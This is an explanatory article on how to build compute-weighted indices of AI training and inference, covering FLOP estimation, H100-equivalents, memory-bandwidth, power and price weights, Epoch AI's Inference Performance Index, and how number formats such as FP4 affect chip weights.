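# Compute-weighted indices of AI training and how their weights should be updated

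## What a compute-weighted index counts

A compute-weighted index is a single figure for how much computation goes into AI. An analyst multiplies the amount of each kind of computation by a weight, adds up the results, and divides the total by the same total for an earlier year. Statisticians measure a country's output in much the same way. They can't add tonnes of wheat to litres of milk, so they weight each one, usually by its price, and add the weighted amounts. An index of AI training needs weights for differences in chips and numerical precision, and for the new methods companies keep finding to get more out of the same arithmetic. A weight that suited 2018 may be badly wrong in 2026.

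### Operations, and operations per second

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers that can have a fractional part. A computer stores such a number roughly as in scientific notation, with a sign, a string of digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. The common 32-bit version uses 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the digits, according to Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* Narrower versions with 16 or 8 bits are less precise, but chips process them faster. The width is called the number format, or precision.

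A FLOP is an amount of work, while FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations a machine does each second. Many writers use "FLOPS" for the rate, which makes the two easy to mix up. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts still use as a reference, has a peak rate of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Most of the figures here come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps the most widely used public databases on AI computing.

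With the rate and the amount apart, three quite different things turn out to go by the name of "AI progress" or "AI scale".

The computing capacity of a stock of chips is a rate, measured in operations per second. *Trends in AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses other chips as a number of H100s. That is about 3 × 10²¹ operations per second at peak.

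A training run, the process that produces a model, uses a total amount of computation. Converting a stock of chips into training runs therefore requires an assumption about how long and how hard the chips work. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month, or around 70 in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. These figures describe the site's capacity rather than its actual use. Companies also use their chips for experiments and for serving finished models to customers, and many of the world's AI chips belong to companies that train no leading model. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page puts the share of global AI compute that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used in 2025 at 20–30%.

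Finally, a model has capabilities, which have no natural unit. Researchers give models many tests and combine the results into a capability index, which gives each model one score.

Chip sales, training compute and model capability grow at different rates. According to Epoch AI's dashboard in November 2026, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5× a year, the compute used in the largest language-model training runs was growing 5× a year, and the top score on Epoch's own capability index was rising 14 points a year.

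Training compute can grow faster than supercomputer performance because companies have also been training for longer. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5× a year between 2019 and 2025, with about 1.6× from more chips and 1.6× from better ones. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs. It expects runs to stop getting longer, because those over about nine months look uneconomic and frontier runs will reach that length around 2027 if the trend continues. If runs do stop getting longer, an index of training runs could slow down while an index of chips kept growing at the same rate.

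### Counting one run

The simplest index of AI training is a plain count of operations, which is what Epoch AI's database of more than 3,700 models uses. According to its *Estimation* page, Epoch AI applies no multiplier for number format, so a 32-bit operation and an 8-bit operation each count once. When a chip fuses a multiplication and an addition into a single step, Epoch AI counts two FLOP, to match how manufacturers quote chip speeds.

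Companies seldom publish the total, so someone has to estimate it. There are two main ways. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually reach. It is typically 30–50% in large runs, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. The other way starts from the model:

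training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × units of training data × passes through the data

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and data is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model does about two to process the token, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more.

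Meta's Llama 2-70B, from 2023, is one of the few large models with enough published detail to try both, and Epoch AI does so in its documentation:

- From the hardware: 1,720,320 chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 311.84 trillion FLOP/s × 0.40 utilisation = 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP.
- From the model: 6 × 70 billion parameters × 2 trillion tokens × 1 pass = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

The two estimates differ by about 9%, which is close given that the 0.40 utilisation was assumed. The database lists 8.1 × 10²³, which implies a utilisation of 0.42. When both methods are available, Epoch AI prefers to count from the model because that avoids guessing the utilisation.

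Training compute is harder to establish for many other models than for Llama 2. Only 1,429 of the 3,731 models in the database have any compute figure, and Epoch AI grades the reliability of the entries. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, at 90% confidence; "likely" means within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within about 31. GPT-4's figure of 2.1 × 10²⁵ is speculative because it relies on secondhand reports of how many chips OpenAI used and for how long. MedBERT's developers did not report the precision they used to train the small medical model, or whether they used the chip's specialised matrix units, and that alone could shift the estimate fourfold.

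When there is almost no other information about a model's training compute, Epoch AI uses a third method, which estimates the compute from the model's test scores. It fits curves of test score against training compute for models whose compute it knows, then uses those curves to find the compute that matches the unknown model's scores. Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to study how test scores depend on compute, because the estimates already assume a relationship between the two. The same warning applies to any index that includes both compute and capability.

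### How fast the plain count has grown

Epoch AI's dashboard shows training compute growing 5× a year (90% interval 4× to 6×) among models that ranked in the top five by training compute when they were released. That rate implies a doubling every 5.2 months and a rise of about 10,000-fold since 2020.

The growth rate depends on which models are included. Epoch AI also fitted a trend to 428 notable models of every sort since 2010, including image classifiers and game-playing systems, and got 4.7× a year, with an interval of 4.3× to 5.2×. The headline figure in the same analysis is 4.4×. Small differences in the rate compound. Over ten years, growth of 5× a year gives a factor of nearly 10 million, while 4.4× gives under 3 million.

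In September 2026, Epoch AI's summary of its findings still listed xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. That is now out of date. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), an Italian translation of a New York Times article, gives an estimate of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, almost twice Grok 4's total. OpenAI has disclosed only that Astra was its largest run and used more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

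The disclosed chip count is one of the four factors in the hardware formula. At the H100's peak speed on 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, 100,000 chips would need around 130 days to do 9 × 10²⁶ operations. Chips twice as fast would need about 65. Both training times are plausible, so the disclosure is consistent with the estimate but does little to confirm it.

The table turns the plain count into an index by dividing every figure by GPT-1's. The FLOP figures come from Epoch AI, except the last, which comes from Internazionale.

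| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Index (GPT-1 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 17,000 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 million |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 12 million |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 28 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 10²⁷ | over 50 million |

GPT-2 is omitted because published figures for its training compute differ widely. Epoch AI puts it at 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, Construction Physics at 2.3 × 10²¹ and Internazionale at about 5 × 10²¹, so its index value would range from about 100 to 300 depending on the source.

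### Where the plain count misleads

GPT-6 Astra's training used 50 million times as many operations as GPT-1's, but they were not the same kind of operation. Developers typically trained with 32-bit numbers before 2019; since then, Pilz and colleagues note, training has moved to 16 bits and partly to 8. If lower-precision operations do less useful work (how much less is debatable), a plain count exaggerates growth, because later totals include more of them.

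Better algorithms cause an error in the opposite direction, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. Developers in 2026 can reach a given level of performance with far fewer operations than in 2018, so the plain count understates how much more their training achieves. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes researchers getting surprising improvements out of limited compute, and companies focusing on improving models that had already been through the expensive first stage of training. Some analysts correct for this with effective compute, which multiplies training compute by the gain from better algorithms.

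Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, so an index of final runs for OpenAI's flagship models would have fallen in 2025. Epoch AI thought GPT-5 had probably taken more compute to develop once experiments were included, since OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development had grown from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Even an unweighted count of final runs therefore implicitly gives each run a weight of one and the experiments behind it a weight of zero.

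### Putting the weights in

All of these choices fit into one formula. Suppose there are several kinds of computation, and write q for the quantity of each kind and w for its weight. Then

index in year t = (w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …) in year t ÷ (w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …) in the reference year

with the same weights above and below the line. The reference year is the year in which the index equals 1 (or 100, if one multiplies through by 100). The plain count is the special case in which every w is 1.

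In an invented example with two kinds of operations, a country's developers do 80 units of 16-bit work and 20 units of 8-bit work in 2024. In 2026 they do 100 units of 16-bit work and 300 units of 8-bit work.

- Give both kinds a weight of 1, and the total goes from 100 to 400. The index for 2026 is 4.0.
- Give 8-bit operations a weight of ½, since they handle half as many bits, and the total goes from 90 to 250. The index is 2.8.

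Growth is either 300% or 180%, even though the same chips did the same work for the same number of hours in both cases.

The index is an average of the growth factors for the two kinds of work, 1.25 for 16-bit and 15 for 8-bit, with each counted according to its share of the weighted total in the reference year. With equal weights the shares are 80% and 20%, so the index is 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 15 = 4.0. Halving the weight on 8-bit work cuts its share to 11%, which lowers the average. Because the index is an average, no choice of positive weights could push it below 1.25 or above 15. If both kinds of work had grown at the same rate, the weights would have made no difference. They matter when the mix is changing, as it constantly is in AI.

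In November 2026 Epoch AI published two figures for one year's growth in the capacity of the world's AI chips. Capacity had grown 2.6× measured by peak 8-bit operations and 4.6× measured by how well the chips run AI agents (systems that work through a task in many steps). The second measure gives more weight to newer chips, which run agents better than you would expect from their peak speeds.

### Reference year and weight year

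The weights also have to come from some year, which need not be the reference year. In the example, suppose that developers in 2024 could get only half as much use out of an 8-bit operation as out of a 16-bit one, but that by 2026 they had learned to get 0.8 as much. The index for 2026 is then 2.8 with weights from 2024 and 3.5 (340 ÷ 96) with weights from 2026. Both series use 2024 as the reference year, so both start at 1.

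Changing the reference year rescales every figure by the same factor, so growth stays the same. If the index is set to 1 in 2026 instead, the first series is 0.36 in 2024 and 1 in 2026, which is still growth of 2.8×. Changing the weight year alters the growth itself, and it can alter which of two countries or companies appears to be growing faster. Writers often use "base year" for either one, which causes confusion because an axis label such as "2024 = 100" gives the reference year but not the year the weights came from.

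No statistical office appears to publish an index of AI training. Researchers have built measures for their own purposes, but each sets only some of the weights. H100-equivalents provide weights for adding up different chips, and effective compute includes a weight for algorithms. Capability indices weight test results rather than computation. A 2026 estimate of US AI production addresses something closer to the wheat-and-milk problem.

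## Converting different chips into one unit

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei all design AI chips, and they replace their designs every year or two. Adding up the world's AI hardware, or even one company's, requires a weight for each model of chip. The most common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which weights a chip by its rated speed at 8-bit arithmetic.

### The H100-equivalent

For each type of chip, Epoch AI calculates

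H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

and then adds up the results for all types. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, its 16-bit speed goes into the formula instead, because the chip has to handle 8-bit numbers at its 16-bit pace.

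The speeds are "dense", meaning that the chip carries out every multiplication. Chipmakers often advertise a speed twice as high, which a chip reaches only when it can skip many multiplications by zero. Mixing the two would make a weight wrong by a factor of two.

Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* comes with a table of quarterly sales that can be used to calculate the weights. In the third quarter of 2024, Nvidia sold about 274,000 H20s, a slowed-down chip it made for China. They count as 41,000 H100e, so each H20 has a weight of 0.15. The 40,000 TPU v6e chips that Google bought that quarter count as 37,000 H100e, a weight of 0.93.

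Epoch AI uses a reference chip because a number of H100s is easier to grasp than a number of operations per second. It picked the H100 because that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Changing the reference chip, like changing the reference year, would not affect growth rates.

The choice of 8-bit arithmetic can change the weights. Epoch AI chose it because companies widely use 8-bit numbers to run models and, as far as it understands, the leading labs also train with them. Most chips would have about the same weight in another format, since halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. Cambricon's Siyuan 590, a Chinese chip, seems to be an exception. Epoch AI gives it a weight of 0.26 of an H100, based on a reported 8-bit speed of 512 trillion operations per second. Its reported 16-bit speed of 345 trillion would give it a weight of 0.35.

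Epoch AI describes H100e as an imperfect proxy based on specifications on paper, but still considers operations per second the single most useful measure. The proxy leaves out memory and the speed of links between chips. The H200 has the same 8-bit speed as the H100 and gets the same weight of 1, even though it has 141 GB of fast memory instead of 80 GB. The H800, another chip for China, also gets a weight of 1, although Nvidia had slowed down the links between chips.

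The chip counts are also uncertain. Most of their 90% intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate, so the count for a single type of chip can easily be as far off as its weight.

### Speed and memory

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can compute with them. Its memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can fetch them, measured in terabytes per second. Computing speed and memory bandwidth rarely improve by the same factor from one chip to the next.

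Suppose a company has 1,000 chips, each with speed 1 and bandwidth 1, and buys another 1,000, each with speed 4 and bandwidth 2. Its total speed grows 5×, from 1,000 to 5,000, while its total bandwidth grows 3×, from 1,000 to 3,000.

How much more work the company can actually do depends on the job. If a chip can calculate and fetch data at the same time, whichever takes longer limits its speed. For a job that needs b units of bandwidth per unit of speed, an old chip runs at the smaller of 1 and 1/b, and a new chip runs at the smaller of 4 and 2/b.

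- If b is ½ or less, all the chips run at full speed and capacity grows 5×.
- If b is 1 or more, bandwidth limits all the chips and capacity grows 3×.
- In between, only the new chips have to wait for memory. At b = ¾ they run at about 2.7, and capacity grows about 3.7×.

Language models do work at both ends of this range. A model first processes the whole input at once (prefill), then writes its answer one token at a time (decode). Prefill involves a lot of arithmetic for every byte the chip reads. In decode, the chip rereads the model's parameters and the saved results from processing the earlier text (the cache) for each new token, and does only a little arithmetic with them.

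Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works this out for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Stored at 4 bits each, the parameters take up 500 GB. The rack can read 576 TB per second, so reading them once takes 0.87 milliseconds, and that one reading serves every request the rack is handling. Now take requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 tokens of output, and let the rack overlap the prefill of some requests with the decode of others, as operators commonly do. For B requests at once:

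- the arithmetic takes about 1.5 × B milliseconds;
- moving the data takes about 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds.

Bandwidth and arithmetic limit the rack equally at around 870 requests. With fewer requests, bandwidth is the limit, and with more, arithmetic is. With 25,000-token inputs, the break-even point drops to 130 requests. The same rack should therefore be weighted by bandwidth or by arithmetic speed depending on how many people are using it and how much text they send.

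These calculations assume peak specifications. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs and estimated that the chips reach about 65% of their peak speed but only 30% of their peak bandwidth, partly because the bandwidth figure also accounts for the time they spend exchanging data with each other. Using those percentages in the two formulas raises the break-even point from 870 requests to about 4,500. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check at once, lowers it again. An outsider would find it hard to tell which limit a given company's chips are hitting.

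In the real world, bandwidth has grown faster than speed, the reverse of the invented example. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the total speed of the world's AI chips was growing 3.4× a year and their total bandwidth 4.1×. After three years at those rates, an index that started at 1 would reach 39 if weighted by speed and 69 if weighted by bandwidth.

Weighting chips by memory bandwidth also works poorly for unusual designs. The usual statistics cover high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory next to the processor in chips from Nvidia and Google. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that Groq's chips have none. They keep their data on the processor itself and can move it at 150 TB per second, compared with 8 for a GB200. An index of high-bandwidth memory would give a Groq chip a weight of zero. Counting the bandwidth of its on-processor memory would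 make it worth almost 19 GB200s, which is too high because that memory holds far less data than high-bandwidth memory.

### Power and price

Power and price are the easiest other weights to find. Epoch AI lists both for each chip alongside its H100e. The table converts all three to weights by dividing them by the H100's figures, which are 700 watts for power and $25,000 for price.

| Chip | Weight by 8-bit speed | Weight by power | Weight by price |
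|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| AMD MI300X | 1.32 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| Google TPU v6e | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The power figure is each chip's thermal design power, roughly the most electricity it can draw for a sustained period. A whole data center draws about twice the total for its chips, according to Epoch AI. Power is a sensible weight for measuring the strain AI puts on the electricity grid, but as a measure of computing it misses every gain in efficiency. An H100 does 3.2 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an A100 on 1.75 times the power, so replacing an A100 with an H100 would multiply the chip's contribution to a power-weighted index by 1.75 and leave out the 1.8× gain in operations per watt.

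One could fix this by multiplying power by the work done per unit of power. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, publishes a benchmark that replays recorded sessions of coding agents and measures how many agents a system can serve per megawatt while responding quickly enough. Multiplying a site's megawatts by that number gives an estimate of how many agents it could serve, but the estimate is a poor guide to how fast the site could train a model.

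Statisticians would normally use price to convert different chips into one unit. In a competitive market, buyers will pay twice as much for a chip only if it is about twice as useful to them, so the price should reflect memory, links, software and anything else they care about. For example, it would reflect the H200's extra memory. Epoch AI estimates that this memory added about $1,000 to Nvidia's costs, which would add about $4,000 to the price at Nvidia's usual margin.

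Prices are hard to compare because AI chips don't all trade in one market. The price of a TPU v6e in the table is what Google pays its supplier Broadcom, while the price of an H100 includes Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%. A million TPU v6e chips count for six times as much as a million H20s if weighted by speed, but a third as much if weighted by price. Epoch AI plans to use the average price across all buyers once outside customers such as Anthropic buy TPUs. If those customers pay more than Google does, each TPU's weight will rise even though the chip is the same.

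Prices also change for reasons unrelated to computing. Epoch AI estimates that the average price of Cambricon's Siyuan 590 rose 26% between 2024 and 2025, from about 46,600 to 58,800 yuan. It suggests that Cambricon gave a discount to ByteDance, almost its only large customer in 2024, and that the US ban on H20 exports then pushed other Chinese companies towards the chip. Rents have risen even more. According to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026), Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. An index weighted by current rents could thus show an unchanged fleet of H100s doubling in size. Fixing prices at one year's level would prevent that, but chips released later would have no price.

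If prices measured usefulness, and usefulness depended only on 8-bit speed, every chip would offer the same performance per dollar. In Epoch AI's figures for the last quarter of 2025, performance per dollar is 1 for the H100 and H200, 1.76 for the GB200, 4.38 for Trainium2 and 5.88 for the TPU v6e. Gaps that wide would be unlikely to last if anyone could buy any of these chips at the listed price.

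Comparing two chips from the same seller avoids most of the problem. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, compared the H200, which Nvidia received a license to sell to China in late 2025, with the newer B300. It found that the H200 offered about 70% of the B300's performance per dollar for 8-bit training and nearly the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Epoch AI's price estimates give similar results, with the average Hopper chip at about $25,600 in 2025 and a GB300, the rack version of the B300, at about $43,000. The GB300 does 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as the H200, so the H200 offers 67% as many per dollar. The H200's memory bandwidth is 4.8 TB per second and the GB300's is 8, so the two are almost equal per dollar. Weighting chips by 8-bit operations will therefore give quite a different estimate of how much export controls cost a Chinese buyer than weighting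 them by memory bandwidth.

### Peak speed and achieved speed

One can measure weights by running the same job on every chip, instead of taking them from a specification sheet. NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a page of performance data, lists results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark, in tokens per second for whole systems. Dividing by the number of chips gives measured weights. The GB300 has 1.5 times the peak 4-bit speed of the GB200 and about 1.5 times the memory, with the same bandwidth. Its measured speed per chip was 1.28 times the GB200's on the model DeepSeek R1, 1.26 times on Llama 3.1 405B and 1.19 times on gpt-oss-120b. The measured weight therefore varies with the model, even within one benchmark and one manufacturer's chips.

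The same chip can also perform very differently in different systems. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), an investment firm's article, cites a test in which a B200 running DeepSeek R1 produced 941 tokens per second in an ordinary 8-chip server and 4,130 in a 72-chip rack. In the MLPerf results, though, GB300s in racks were about 1% slower per chip on DeepSeek R1 than B300s in 8-chip servers.

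The difference probably comes from how quickly each user has to get an answer, since that part of the MLPerf list sets no time limits. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives an example from Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 48,929 tokens per second, or 32 for each user, and waits for the first token reached nine seconds or more. With five requests, it produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 for each user. A weight based on total tokens per second would therefore differ by a factor of about 60 between the two cases.

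Software also affects measured weights. According to Wing VC, AMD's MI355X ran the model Qwen3.5 at 192 tokens per second in February 2026 and at 3,660 in May, after three changes to the open-source program that ran the model. An index with measured weights would have multiplied the weight of every MI355X by 19 in those three months. That could be right for measuring how much work people could get out of the chips at the time, if they all relied on that program, but it makes no sense for comparing the hardware.

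Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* describes a model benchmark as a snapshot for a given model, scale and platform. Peak speed, by contrast, stays the same for the life of the chip and is available even for chips that few outsiders have tested, including many of Huawei's, but no training run reaches it. The best approach may be to calculate from a chip's specifications how fast it should do a stated job, then check the calculation against tests.

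### The Inference Performance Index

On 9 November 2026, Epoch AI published an index of this kind. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, describes it as a way to compare chips on inference (running trained models) that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Nexithon Technologies reports that the index uses the GB300 as its unit rather than the H100.

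According to the Russian trade-press article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when running AI agents. Each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier text already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process. The estimate depends on the chip's speed, its memory size and bandwidth, how fast it exchanges data with other chips, and whether it can use low-precision numbers.

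Agents rely on memory because at each step of a task the model needs everything that came before. Keeping the cache saves the chips from processing the old text again. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, long conversations fill the chips' memory, and operators then have to move caches to slower storage or other machines.

On this measure a GB300 is worth about 25 H100s, according to Nexithon Technologies, although it has only 2.5 times the 8-bit speed. The Russian article puts it at 8 H200s. Together those figures make an H200 worth about three H100s. But the two chips have the same speed and the H200 has only 1.76 times the memory, so no weighted average of the speed and memory ratios could come to three.

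A rough calculation with Kimi K2.6, the model in Epoch AI's May article, shows how this can happen. The parameters take up 500 GB, and the cache takes up about 35 kB per token of earlier text, or 9.2 GB for a request with 262,000 tokens.

- Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory between them. Once the parameters are loaded, 140 GB is left, enough for 15 requests.
- Eight H200s have 1,128 GB, which leaves 628 GB, enough for 68 requests.

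So 1.76 times the memory gives about 4.5 times the room for users. The published index also depends on speed and bandwidth, and may assume a different model, so its ratio needn't match. Fast links between chips also leave more room for users, because 72 chips with fast enough links can share one copy of the parameters, while the same number of chips in eight-chip servers would need nine copies. Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 in a 72-chip rack scores about 1.9 times as high on the index as a B300 in an 8-chip server.

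The index also changes how the H200 compares with the B300. Per dollar, the H200 had about 70% of the B300's performance on 8-bit training and equal bandwidth. The H200 costs about 60% as much as the B300 but has one-eighth of its weight in the index, so it offers only about a fifth as much agentic inference per dollar.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to worldwide chip sales and found that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6×, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6×. The Russian article says the comparison runs from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. By then, Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, made up 73% of agentic inference capacity and 50% of peak 8-bit compute. A Blackwell chip therefore counts for about 2.7 times as much per unit of 8-bit compute as the average of the other chips. Agentic capacity grew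 faster than 8-bit compute mostly because Blackwell's share of the total rose.

The 90% interval on the 4.6× is 4.2× to 5.1×, but it covers only uncertainty about how many chips of each kind companies bought, not errors in the weights. The Russian article reports that when Epoch AI checked the index against real runs of the model Kimi K3, GB300s achieved about half of the calculated throughput. This single check covered only one type of chip, so it can't show whether other chips fall short by the same fraction. If they all do, the growth rate is unaffected, because the weights keep the same ratios. If newer chips fall further short than older ones, perhaps because their software is less mature, then 4.6× is too high.

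In May, Epoch AI had estimated that the world's inference capacity was growing 3.4× a year, the same as total compute. That calculation was for racks of 72 chips and depended on speed and bandwidth. It didn't count any benefit from having more memory left over for caches. Much of the gap between the two estimates probably comes from that method and from the fact that 4.6× describes a single year, in which buyers moved from Hopper to Blackwell.

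Another year like that is unlikely. According to the Russian article, going from an H200 to a GB300 multiplies agentic capacity per chip by 8, but going from a GB300 to its Vera Rubin successor will multiply it by about 2.2. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier. The total can't keep growing 4.6× a year if the additions to it are growing only 3.3×.

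### One weight for training and inference

Pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, resembles prefill. All the text is available from the start, so the chips can process many tokens in parallel and do a lot of arithmetic for each byte they fetch. Peak speed in the developer's number format, multiplied by utilisation, is therefore a good weight for pre-training. That makes H100e a reasonable unit for chips used mainly for pre-training.

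Serving agents depends much more on memory and links, so something like the Inference Performance Index suits it better. Ordinary chat falls in between. Epoch AI estimated that the world's GB200s and GB300s at the end of 2025 could together have generated 20 billion tokens a second for 8,000-token requests, but only 500 million for 128,000-token requests. The weights would presumably shift with request length, so even an inference index needs a stated mix of work.

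Using one weight for both training and inference can cause large errors. Suppose one company has a million H100s and another has 400,000 GB300s. Both have 1 million H100e, so they look equally able to serve agents. But for agentic inference, the first company's chips are equivalent to only 40,000 GB300s, so the second company could serve ten times as many agents. If an analyst used the inference index for training as well, the second company would also seem to have ten times the training capacity. It probably does have some advantage in training, because its chips have faster links, but far less than that.

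Training is also becoming more like inference. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model make many attempts at a problem and rewards the successful ones, and producing the attempts is decode work. The more of its training a company does this way, the less well 8-bit speed predicts how quickly it can finish training.

The H20 is probably the clearest example of how the choice of unit changes the total. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 963,000 of them in 2024, which comes to 144,000 H100e. Nvidia had cut the chip's speed to comply with US export rules but gave it slightly more memory bandwidth than the H100, 4 TB per second against 3.35. Weighted by bandwidth, the same chips equal about 1.15 million H100s, eight times as many. The H100e figure is the better guide to how large a model Chinese companies could pre-train with them, while the bandwidth figure gives a closer idea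 of how many users they could serve.

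## Weighting operations by numeric precision

H100-equivalents rate every chip by its speed at 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the older Hopper chips can't, and the B300 does 4-bit operations three times as fast as 8-bit ones. Whether this extra speed should raise the B300's weight depends on how much useful training a 4-bit operation does and whether developers train with 4-bit numbers.

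### What fewer bits buy and what they cost

Chips process narrow numbers faster because the circuits that add and multiply them are simpler, so more circuits fit on a chip. Narrow numbers also use less memory and bandwidth. According to Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Blackwell chips multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast as numbers in BF16, a common 16-bit format. With 4-bit numbers, the GB200 is four times as fast as with BF16, and the GB300 is six times as fast. Going from 8 bits to 4 roughly halves the memory that the numbers occupy.

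FP4 increases rounding error. It has one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the digits, so it can hold only eight sizes of number: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Real models contain a much wider range, so the chip rescales numbers in small blocks before rounding them. In NVFP4, Nvidia's version of the format, each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, which turns the largest number in the block into 6. Counting the scale factor, each number takes about 4.5 bits.

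Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.9. Dividing every number in the block by 0.15 turns 0.9 into 6. It turns 0.37 into 2.47, which rounds to 2, the nearest available value. The chip therefore treats 0.37 as 0.30, which is 19% too low. A value of 0.03 becomes 0.2, rounds to 0 and drops out of the calculation.

These errors do the most harm when they all go the same way, because training makes many small corrections to the parameters and a consistent bias in them builds up. Nvidia's researchers therefore round the corrections at random. For example, 2.47 becomes 3 with a probability of 47% and 2 otherwise, which is correct on average. They also mix groups of numbers together before rounding, so that one unusually large number is less likely to make its neighbours round to 0.

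Low-precision runs normally mix formats. In Nvidia's recipe, only the large matrix multiplications run in 4 bits. The master copy of the parameters stays in 32 bits, and several sensitive steps stay in 16 or 32 bits. In "FP4 training", then, most but not all of the arithmetic is in 4 bits.

### Three weighting rules

There are three simple ways to deal with number formats in an index.

- Count every operation alike. Epoch AI does this for training runs. For chips, it means adding up each chip's operations per second in its fastest format.
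- Fix one format and rate every chip in it, as H100-equivalents do with 8-bit numbers.
- Multiply operations by their bit length, so that a 4-bit operation counts half as much as an 8-bit one.

The US government uses the bit-length rule to decide which chips need an export license. Its measure is total processing performance (TPP). IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the Institute for Progress, gives a formula that amounts to:

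TPP = the highest value of (peak operations per second × bits per number) among the formats the chip supports

TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operations. If speed doubles each time the bit length halves, TPP is the same in every format. The H200 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and half as many 16-bit operations, so its TPP is 15,832 in both formats. The B200 does 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations, so its TPP is 36,000 in both.

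The B300 breaks the pattern, with 4,500 trillion operations per second in 8 bits and 13,500 trillion in 4 bits. Its 8-bit speed gives a TPP of 36,000 and its 4-bit speed gives 54,000. TPP uses the higher figure, so the B300 rates 1.5 times as high as the B200, although the two chips are equally fast in 8 bits. Cambricon's Siyuan 590 deviates in the other direction. Its reported speeds give 4,096 in 8 bits and 5,520 in 16 bits, so its TPP is based on its 16-bit speed.

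The table uses IFP's figures for servers with eight chips and sets the H200 server to 1.

| Rule | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every operation alike, fastest format | 1 | 4.5 | 6.75 |
| 8-bit operations only | 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Bit length (TPP) | 1 | 2.25 | 3.4 |

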